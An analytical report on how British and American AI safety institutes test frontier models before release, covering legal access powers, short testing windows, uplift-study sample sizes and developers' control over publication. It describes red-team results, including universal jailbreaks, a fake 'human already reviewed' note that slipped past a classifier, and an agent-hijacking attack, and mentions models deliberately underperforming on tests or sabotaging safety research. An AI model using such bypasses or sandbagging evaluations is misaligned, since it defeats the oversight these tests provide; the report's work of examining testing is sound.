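The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the fullest case for legal powers in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly, it argued that the voluntary system denies testers effective access and gives AISI no power to block a harmful release or attach conditions to it. It also argued that company interests influence which evaluations get done, because developers care most about performance and risks to their reputation. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". After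 the Mythos 5.1 exclusion, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex made the same case more briefly, writing that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth".

A legal right of access would deal well with some of these problems. If the law covered every model above a threshold, developers could no longer choose which models were tested. An institute could publish an embarrassing result without worrying about losing access to the next model, and ministers would not have to treat a private company's cooperation as a favour.

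Legal powers would not necessarily have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's strongest sanction against a foreign developer is to keep its product off the British market, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A carefully drafted law might reach Mythos 5.1 through Fable 5.1, because the two share an underlying model, but Parliament would have to define what is being tested. eWeek raises a similar problem with AI agents, because a law could cover the model alone or the model with its tools, network access and permission to act, and the results could be very different.

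American law is a harder obstacle. If the US government used export controls to forbid a transfer to AISI that British law required, the developer would have to break one country's law or withdraw from Britain, and few would choose to break American law. A British statute works best against a developer that is reluctant for its own reasons, and the evidence suggests that such reluctance was not the main problem in September 2026.

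### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission seek restrictions on a model or its withdrawal from the market.

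A developer that refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger incentive to grant access than brief bad publicity.

The Act's main weakness is timing. It does not require developers to give the Commission every new model before release, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers of the most capable models must carry out their own evaluations, but the Commission's power to run tests itself applies most clearly to models already on sale in the EU. That power therefore does not directly replace the early testing that developers voluntarily allow AISI to do. For the same reason as in Britain, it is doubtful that the power covers a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic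 did not offer in Europe.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiating for access, and did not have Mythos 5.1. This is only weak evidence about the AI Act, because ENISA doesn't hold the Commission's powers. But it shows that having a large market doesn't guarantee early access when a developer has not been compelled to give it.

### Does voluntary cooperation go deeper?

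Defenders of the voluntary system can point to the access developers have given without being forced. Ticong reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" for the British and American institutes from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI says it can have filters disabled because it is "a trusted testing partner".

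A legal duty to provide access might give testers less help than voluntary cooperation does. Testers need developers to explain how a safeguard works, fix broken access quickly and pass on information that no official knew to ask for. A company facing a fine might communicate through its lawyers and supply only what the statute lists. Disputes over the scope of a demand could also last longer than the few weeks in which a pre-release test is useful.

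This is a reasonable prediction, but the available evidence doesn't test it, because AISI has never had compulsory powers and the Commission's are only four months old. A country could also combine the two systems. A law could set a minimum, such as access to the unguarded model for a fixed period, and leave developers free to offer more. AISI's relationship with developers would probably become somewhat less friendly, but AISI could still require the minimum when a company refused access.

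### Access would not guarantee publication

The AI Act gives the Commission no general duty to publish what it finds when it evaluates a model. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, other confidential information, and public and national security interests. A finding that a model gives real help with a biological weapon could fall under several of those protections. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to publish summaries of their safety reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers write these summaries themselves and can leave out sensitive material.

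Britain has no bill to examine, and public debate there has been almost entirely about access and the power to stop a release. A statute that gave AISI every frontier model a month before release could still leave the public knowing no more about uplift than it does today. AISI might even leave more results unpublished, because it would have more of them and could still keep them within government.

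A modest duty to publish would help without exposing dangerous details. Parliament could require AISI to state, for each major model, whether it had asked for access, when it received the model, and whether the safeguards were on. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told a newspaper that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, which is how the public found out.

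## How much can be tested before a model is released?

When a developer gives AISI or CAISI early access to a model, the access usually lasts about a week, judging by the few cases where the length has been published. That is enough time for automated tests and a few days of expert probing, but rarely for a human uplift study, the only kind of test that measures uplift directly. Short access makes null results less reliable than positive ones, because testers who have found no dangerous ability by the fifth day may simply have run out of time.

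### AISI's timings and the known access windows

In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) sorted its tests into three tiers and gave a duration for each. Tier 1 consists of automated tests across many areas. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. AISI expects low accuracy at this tier and has little confidence that the scores capture the best a model can do.

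If Tier 1 suggests that a model is more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, staff move to Tier 2, which takes one to two weeks. They tune prompts and tools by hand, devise new attacks on the safeguards and add some expert red teaming. Tier 3 is for large jumps in ability or worrying Tier 2 results. It involves full expert red teaming, can include a human uplift study, and takes several weeks. If "several" means at least three, a model that goes through every tier in sequence needs five weeks or more.

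AISI called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and the timings are now two years old. Since then, better tools have probably sped up some of the automated work, and longer agent tasks have probably slowed other parts. Recruiting and observing human volunteers is unlikely to have become much faster.

The known access windows are much shorter than five weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists figures that an AI model collected from system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen then spot-checked them. The table compares some of these figures with AISI's timings. METR and SecureBio are private evaluators, included for comparison.

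| Model and launch | Tester | Known time | What fits, on AISI's timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing | Tiers 1 and 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before launch | Tier 1, if nothing goes wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Tier 1, or a short Tier 2 exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | Tier 1 and a little of Tier 2 |
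| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Tier 1 tests, without the full checks and report |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Tier 1 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Tier 1, or a short Tier 2 exercise |

None of these windows is long enough for Tier 3 testing. Under the tiered system, an alarming early result therefore calls for a longer test that cannot finish in time unless the developer delays the launch. A careful tester may also decline to judge a model when time is short, as happened with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first version 12 days before launch but gave no formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

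The latest published figure for AISI's access is the three working days it had with Opus 4.6. AISI has tested newer models since, but public accounts omit the length of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reproduces AISI's findings at length but does not state how long AISI had the model. The British government told ITPro that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but gave no duration either. The access window for Mythos 5.1 was zero. The American review framework allows up to 30 days for the models it covers, which would be enough for Tiers 1 and 2, but nobody has published how much of that time testers get.

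It's unclear whether testing windows have lengthened since February. The list is also a poor sample, as miclchen acknowledges, because it includes only cases where somebody disclosed the duration. Most of the government figures come from one developer, Anthropic, which may have given testers less time than its rivals did or just been more open about it.

The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most test methods and serious risks, more than six times as long as AISI had with Opus 4.6. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or rerun the ones that failed.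 Even 20 business days would be tight for an uplift study that began only after two earlier tiers.

### Why an uplift study takes weeks

The size of an uplift study depends on how small an effect it needs to detect. For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate with existing tools and p₂ the rate with the model. The value z₁ sets the risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 for a 5% risk in a two-sided test. The value z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect, called the power of the study, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

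In the example from the first section, 10% of novices succeed with a search engine and 25% succeed with a model. The formula gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 97

The study therefore needs about 97 people in each group, or 194 in total. A third group, using the released version with its safeguards on, would bring the total to 291. Smaller effects need far larger studies, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people per group. Detecting the 2-point uplift of the guarded model in that example would take more than 3,800 per group.

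A study with only 20 people in each group would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 25%. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the model raised the success rate to about 47%. If such a study finds no significant difference, it rules out only a very large effect.

If each participant works for eight hours, as in METR's harmless pilot, and the test site seats 20 people a day, the sessions for 194 people would take about ten working days. Expert grading would add more time. A task in a real laboratory would take much longer than eight hours.

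AISI could save time by testing the search-engine group, which doesn't need the model, before the model arrives. Testing the remaining 97 people would then take five working days, which just fits in a week. But the two groups would no longer take the test at the same time under the same conditions, so a difference in recruits or instructions could be mistaken for uplift. There would also be no spare time to deal with a software fault, and hardly any to tell the developer about the result before launch.

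### The first joint test

CAISI and AISI, then called US AISI and UK AISI, first tested an unreleased model together in the autumn of 2024. The model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their technical report in November.

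Staff first ran preliminary versions of the tests on a "development set" of tasks and read the results for problems that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and software environments to fix those problems, then ran the full set of tests. Finally, they reviewed and wrote up the results, correcting a few bugs in the test tasks that they had not noticed earlier.

The first two steps are elicitation, and they take time that a tester might otherwise spend collecting results. They matter because the institutes tested the model as an agent with software tools, and an agent can fail a task because of a badly worded instruction or a broken tool.

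For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research work, such as interpreting DNA sequences or reading tables in papers. It tested the model on some of the benchmark's eight categories and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except the one on reading tables. With tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

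A short testing window can hide what a model can do, as the sequence questions show. The model scored below the experts until it was given tools, and then it scored above them. A team that ran out of time before building the tools would have reported that the model scored well below the experts.

These scores still don't measure uplift, because no novices took part. The British institute might have had more direct evidence, but the report says only that "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". This wording implies that the institute had findings, but the report doesn't explain why they were withheld.

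The institutes told readers in a disclaimer not to treat the published results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They described the findings as preliminary and as a partial assessment of a narrow set of areas at one point in time. They had tested a pre-release version, and an updated version might perform differently.

The institutes also warned that, because testing time was limited, users would probably find further techniques that improved the model's performance and got past its safeguards more thoroughly. They had spent much less on running the model than it would have cost to pay a human for the same tasks, so somebody willing to spend more might get better results. They wrote that more time, more resources and more varied agent designs would allow firmer conclusions. The errors they expected would therefore mostly understate what the model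 could do.

The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, did not cover safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the version they received lacked the full set of protections planned for release. It also made errors when calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their agents and ran all the tests, but some faults remained, so they made further fixes and ran everything again.

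On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts each and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges. On AISI's own easier tasks, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model scored 90%. The institutes said that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests, so faults in the early version they tested might partly explain its lower score on AISI's tasks. The biology part of the report again contained only American results.

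### What a null result means under different kinds of access

Both time and access limit what a test can show. A null result always has several possible explanations, and each kind of access helps rule out some of them.

| What testers have | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain a null result |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary public interface | Very little | Safeguards, limits on use, weak prompts, or a real lack of ability |
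| A helpful-only model with filters off | Refusals and filters hid the ability | Weak prompts or tools, or a model that deliberately underperforms |
| The model's full written reasoning | Some hidden refusals and deliberate underperformance | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the testers' own data | The ability needed a little more training to appear | Attackers with better data or more computing power |
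| Details of the safeguards | Testers attacked the wrong parts | Attacks that nobody on the team thought of |
| Regular contact with the developer's technical staff | Faults in the set-up, or known methods that testers missed | Whatever the developer does not know or does not share |

Access to a helpful-only model makes the largest difference in testing for uplift, because without it testers can mistake refusals for inability. The ordinary interface may also limit the number of queries, which Charnock and colleagues note can leave too few results for a statistically reliable answer.

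Fine-tuning can show whether a model has dangerous knowledge that prompting does not bring out but a little extra training would. If testers fine-tune a helpful-only model on relevant material and it still performs badly, the null result is much stronger. This test matters most for models that users can fine-tune or that somebody might steal, since an ordinary customer of a closed chatbot can't retrain it.

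Knowing how safeguards work mainly helps testers evaluate the safeguards themselves. If testers know how a filter works and still can't get past it, that is better evidence of its strength than failure by testers who know nothing about it. But if they do get past it using inside information, that is weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same.

Contact with a developer's technical staff affects test results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks to talk with the people who have tested the model most, and asks for the developer's own results so that it can calibrate its tests. If the developer has already seen the model complete a task and AISI can't reproduce it, AISI learns that its own set-up is at fault. A developer can also give weaker help without sharing its data. For one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

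Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three levels. At the first, testers can query the model, including helpful-only versions, read its reasoning and switch off its filters, but they see little of its inner workings. The second adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which can give more precise scores from fewer runs. At the third, testers can inspect and alter the model's internal activity as it works, which may reveal abilities that it doesn't display. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying this third level on a closed model.

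All three levels assume at least 20 business days. AISI had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less time than even the first level assumes. Deeper access can make up for some lost time. For example, testers who can see word probabilities need fewer runs. But testers also need time to use what they receive, and a tester with three days gains little from detailed documentation of the model's training.

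The vocabulary for describing access is not settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, found no agreed meaning of "sufficient" access. It covered private evaluators and excluded governments. It used the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but put the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions at the second level instead of the first. A statement that testers had "level 1 access" is therefore ambiguous unless it lists what they received.

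Access can also vary within a single AISI study. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research. AISI could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Finding no sabotage by GPT-5 would therefore have been somewhat weaker evidence than the same finding for the other models. The study did not concern uplift, so AISI used at least some of its early access to Opus 4.5 for other research.

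Testers also have to trust the developer's description of the model. When a developer supplies a helpful-only model, testers normally can't check that it is otherwise as capable as the version for sale, so a null result depends on that description as well as on the test. There's no sign that any developer has given AISI or CAISI a deliberately weakened model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based partly on how much an auditor relies on the company's word. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

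### When the released model differs from the tested one

Even a thorough test applies only to the version the testers had. Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and often keep training after sending one to testers. Any changes between that version and the one the public gets are therefore untested.

In a recent case, AISI tested early snapshots of Claude Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks, while Anthropic ran most of its own evaluations on the final version. On one network, an early snapshot completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The released model might do better or worse, and AISI's figures can't show which. Anthropic's card for the model has sections on AISI's cyber and alignment tests but none on biology tests by AISI.

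Results from an early test can err in either direction. Further training may make the model more capable, so that an early null result no longer holds. Fixing a fault in how the model uses tools, like the one in the early o1, could improve its performance on many tasks at once. A developer may also add safeguards after the test, in which case the early result overstates what an ordinary user can get.

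Longer access windows can widen the gap between the version tested and the version released. If testers need 20 business days before a launch, the developer has to hand over a version that will be at least a month old at release. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may change significantly during that period. An institute therefore has to choose between testing an early version thoroughly and testing the final version quickly.

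AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model that sufficiently resembles the one due for release, though it acknowledged that nobody has precisely defined sufficient resemblance. One workable compromise would be to run the slow tests on the early version and the automated tests on both versions. If the automated scores matched, the slow results would probably apply to the final version too. If the scores had jumped, readers would at least know that the earlier null result was out of date. This depends on the automated tests being sensitive to the same abilities as the slow ones, which AISI regards as an open question.

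*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators start earlier, working alongside a model's training so that their tests don't delay its release. In early pilots, they could give tests to the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This would save a lot of time, but it conflicts with AISI's need to keep its questions from developers. AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log its queries, because a developer that knows the questions could train a model to answer or decline them, and handing over the whole test would reveal much more than logged queries would.

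The gap persists after release. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments are one-off, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them. A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. For an uplift finding, the conditions would include the model version, the tools it could use and the state of its safeguards.

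### What the institutes achieved with deeper access

Still, the institutes have found serious problems when developers gave them proper access. In 2025, both AISI and CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic over several months, and the developers changed their products as a result.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI received helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. The teams met about once a week. AISI would break a safeguard, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

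AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past safeguards for many different harmful requests. Others concerned product configuration mistakes that let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack on the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

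CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A tester with three days might have recorded the two vulnerabilities as harmless.

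Both institutes attacked Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed a request could get past an early classifier. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its defences instead of fixing only that flaw. Anthropic had given them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and live access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding.

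Most of these details come from the developers, who had an interest in presenting the collaborations as a success, but the institutes supported their accounts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work required in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST credited the security improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations.

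The collaborations are convincing evidence that voluntary access can make products safer, but they provide less evidence about uplift. The testers were looking for ways past the safeguards, and one working attack proves that such a way exists. Showing that a model adds little to a novice's abilities requires a broad search or a large human study, and neither developer's account describes one. The successes also depended on having time. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

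AISI makes better use of short testing windows by designing its tests in advance, and by reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model. The draft covers the background, the methods, the scoring and the kind of headline claims to expect. Staff then spend the window running tests and filling in results. It is also harder to move the threshold for "concerning" after seeing the score if a colleague has already approved that threshold in writing.

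Some testing work can't be done in advance because it requires the model itself. AISI leaves the final prompts and tool settings out of its advance plans because staff can settle them only once they have access. It could not have prepared for o1's particular faults with tools. It could recruit and vet the 194 volunteers for an uplift study months ahead, but half of them would still need to spend a day each using the new model.

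## What can a developer change or delay before findings are published?

AISI and CAISI share findings with developers before publishing them, but outsiders don't know what a developer may do with a draft. Public documents neither give developers a veto over government reports nor rule one out. Private evaluators have disclosed more about their terms. METR, a nonprofit, has worked under terms ranging from full approval by the developer to no veto at all. Its reports show that a developer can remove most of the important evidence without changing the report's main conclusion.

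### Five powers that "review" can mean

Pre-publication review lets a developer see a draft finding and respond to it. Suppose AISI drafts a report on an uplift study with the invented figures used earlier. In the study, 10% of novices finish a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with a search engine, 25% with the helpful-only model, and 12% with the released version. The draft also describes a way to bypass the safeguards.

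A developer allowed to correct only factual errors could point out that AISI had tested an outdated version or had left a filter on by mistake. Such corrections make the report more accurate and can raise or lower the figures. But a developer could also dispute whether the volunteers were novices, or whether 15 points is a "large" uplift. Those are judgements, and the developer could easily present its objections to them as factual corrections.

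If the developer had a right to remove trade secrets, it could cut how its safeguards work, how it made the helpful-only version and perhaps how much computing power the test used. The 15 points would still be published, but readers would know less about the conditions behind them and might be unable to tell whether an attacker on a small budget would get the same help.

Removing hazardous detail would take out the method used to bypass the model's safeguards and probably the name of the task. Nobody should publish a working bypass, so the developer and the public mostly have the same interest here. But an alarming result may be reduced to "some help with some biological tasks", while a null result can appear nearly in full because it contains little that an attacker could use. Readers who trust specific findings more than vague ones will then underrate the alarming ones.

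A developer can make a finding useless by delaying it, even without changing the text. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a 90-day hold on a finding about Opus 4.5 would have ended at about the time Opus 4.6 replaced it.

A developer with a right of approval can do all of this by withholding approval until the testers make the changes it wants. It can also block the report entirely, in which case the public may never learn that a test took place, as it would from a redacted report. Even if the developer never uses the right, it can affect what the testers write, because they know about it.

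### What is known about AISI and CAISI

Developers learn the institutes' results well before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI both had the findings of the 2024 joint tests before they released the models. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out 28 days after that model's release, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1's. There is no sign that either company asked for the delay, and the institutes also had technical reports to finish.

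It is unknown whether a developer can redact, delay or block a report before publication. The agreements are mostly secret, and no known institute policy, released record, or statement to Parliament or Congress settles the question.

The closest thing to a public rule is a policy AISI adopted early on. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a technology trade association, AISI would publish selected results "with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information". That covers trade secrets and hazardous detail but leaves open who decides what counts as proprietary. AISI would often have to ask the developer, because an outsider can't easily tell which details of a safeguard a rival would value. Developers may therefore have some influence over redactions even if no contract grants it.

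The institutes have published findings that embarrass developers, which is some evidence against a developer veto. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. The British team found that its mix of public and private jailbreaks could "routinely" do so. AISI's August 2026 incident report was even more embarrassing for Anthropic. A company with a veto and a strong wish to protect its image would probably have blocked or softened these passages. Either the developers had no veto or they chose not to use one. The published reports can't show whether a developer blocked others.

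The absence of British biology findings from both joint reports is harder to explain. A developer might have objected, officials might have ordered the findings withheld, or AISI might have decided by itself. The reports cover models from two rival companies but use the same sentence about the gap. It would be a coincidence if both companies had objected only to the biology findings, so a general AISI policy on biology seems more likely than pressure from a developer.

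Parliament could ask AISI directly about its publication terms, but one committee has had trouble getting a meeting. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed the committee's July request for a meeting after almost two months. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so the delay doesn't suggest that AISI was avoiding questions about its contracts.

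### When the developer reports the results itself

The public also learns about the institutes' work from system cards. Developers write these cards, so even without a right of review, they can choose which of an institute's findings to include and how to describe them.

In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports the findings of the institutes and private testers in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It gave the card for its model o3 as an example but did not define either condition. Both a null result and an alarming result on biological uplift would be relevant, but a company could more easily claim that the alarming one was impossible to publish.

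UK AISI's 2025 work on safeguards is the clearest case of an institute leaving developers to report its findings. AISI's short post about its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic contains no test results and refers readers to the companies' websites. Everything the public knows about AISI's dozen or more vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 therefore comes from OpenAI. OpenAI describes the flaws fairly candidly, but it had already fixed most of the ones it describes. Readers can't tell whether AISI found others that remained unfixed.

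Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is much fuller. It reports AISI's cyber results at length, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide bad news. But the card has no section on biology tests by AISI. In their 2024 reports, the institutes at least disclosed that British biology findings existed and that AISI was withholding them. The Opus 5 card has no such statement, so the missing section could mean that AISI ran no biology tests, that AISI withheld the results, or that Anthropic left them out.

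GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how a developer's summary can be accurate and still mislead. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI could not verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards. If a developer's card says that AISI tested the safeguards and that the developer then improved them, both statements may be true, but a hurried reader will assume that AISI checked the improved version.

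The developer's system card is sometimes a better source than the outside evaluator's report. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, readers asked which version of the model it had tested. Sato, who works at METR, answered that it was the "thinking" version and that OpenAI's system card made this clearer than METR's report did. It is probably most useful for both the developer and the evaluator to publish, since each can then expose gaps in the other's account.

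### The terms private evaluators work under

METR's agreements with developers are the best documented, because METR describes the developer's rights in its reports. These agreements have varied widely within a single year.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. That reason justifies review by lawyers more easily than review by communications staff, who normally protect a company's reputation.

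*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that, as late as October, Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, though METR's disclosure is the only reason readers know this, and METR changed no conclusions. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low.

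By then, Anthropic had promised better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it gave a METR team employee-like access and gave up its veto over the team's reports, but kept a right to require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators got less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic argued that it can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

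The first results under the new terms came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

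A related disagreement shows how much a short public statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. Its private estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

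Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. A published uplift finding could omit its uncertainty in the same way. If the threshold were 15 points, "below our threshold for concern" could describe an estimate of 2 points or one of 14.9 with a wide margin of error.

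Withheld evidence can be worse than the public evidence, so readers can't assume a redaction is harmless. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that examples withheld from the public made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the GPT-5 evaluation, however, Sato said that none of what METR had redacted affected the conclusions. He listed the redactions as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Two cases can't establish how often withheld evidence is worse.

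OpenAI adopted similar terms in mid-November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They can refuse to delay, though an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find that hard.

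The table compares these terms with what is known about the government institutes.

| Arrangement | Could the developer redact? | Could it block publication? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Yes, non-public information | No | A company could leave silently partway through |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes | Standard nondisclosure agreement |
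| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes, any part | Yes | Anthropic used neither right |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Yes, non-public information | No | METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Yes, confidential information | No | OpenAI may request delays |
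| AISI and CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | Developers receive findings before release |

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that "tensions over publishing findings" had already threatened the independence of the newer embedded evaluations, which OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in September. They also point out that these evaluations still rely on the companies' goodwill.

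METR's experience is only a rough guide to AISI's. METR mostly studies whether developers could lose control of their models, so its evidence often concerns training and internal systems, which involve many trade secrets. An uplift study is mainly about what volunteers managed to do, so it would probably lose less to trade-secret redactions and more to cuts for hazardous detail. As a government institute, AISI may also be able to insist on better terms than a nonprofit can. The two are not entirely separate, since METR lists AISI among its funders.

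### Sponsors' rights in drug trials

Medicine has much better data on this kind of control. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 trials initiated by drug and device companies and approved by the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in 1994 and 1995. They compared each trial's protocol, the plan researchers file before the trial begins, with the articles that later reported its results.

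Forty of the 44 protocols (91%) restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions.

That last result is the most useful one for interpreting AISI's and CAISI's reports. None of the articles on the 44 trials mentioned sponsor control, even though half of the trials gave the sponsor ownership or a right of approval. AISI's reports don't mention a developer's right to approve them, but this is therefore only weak evidence that no such right exists.

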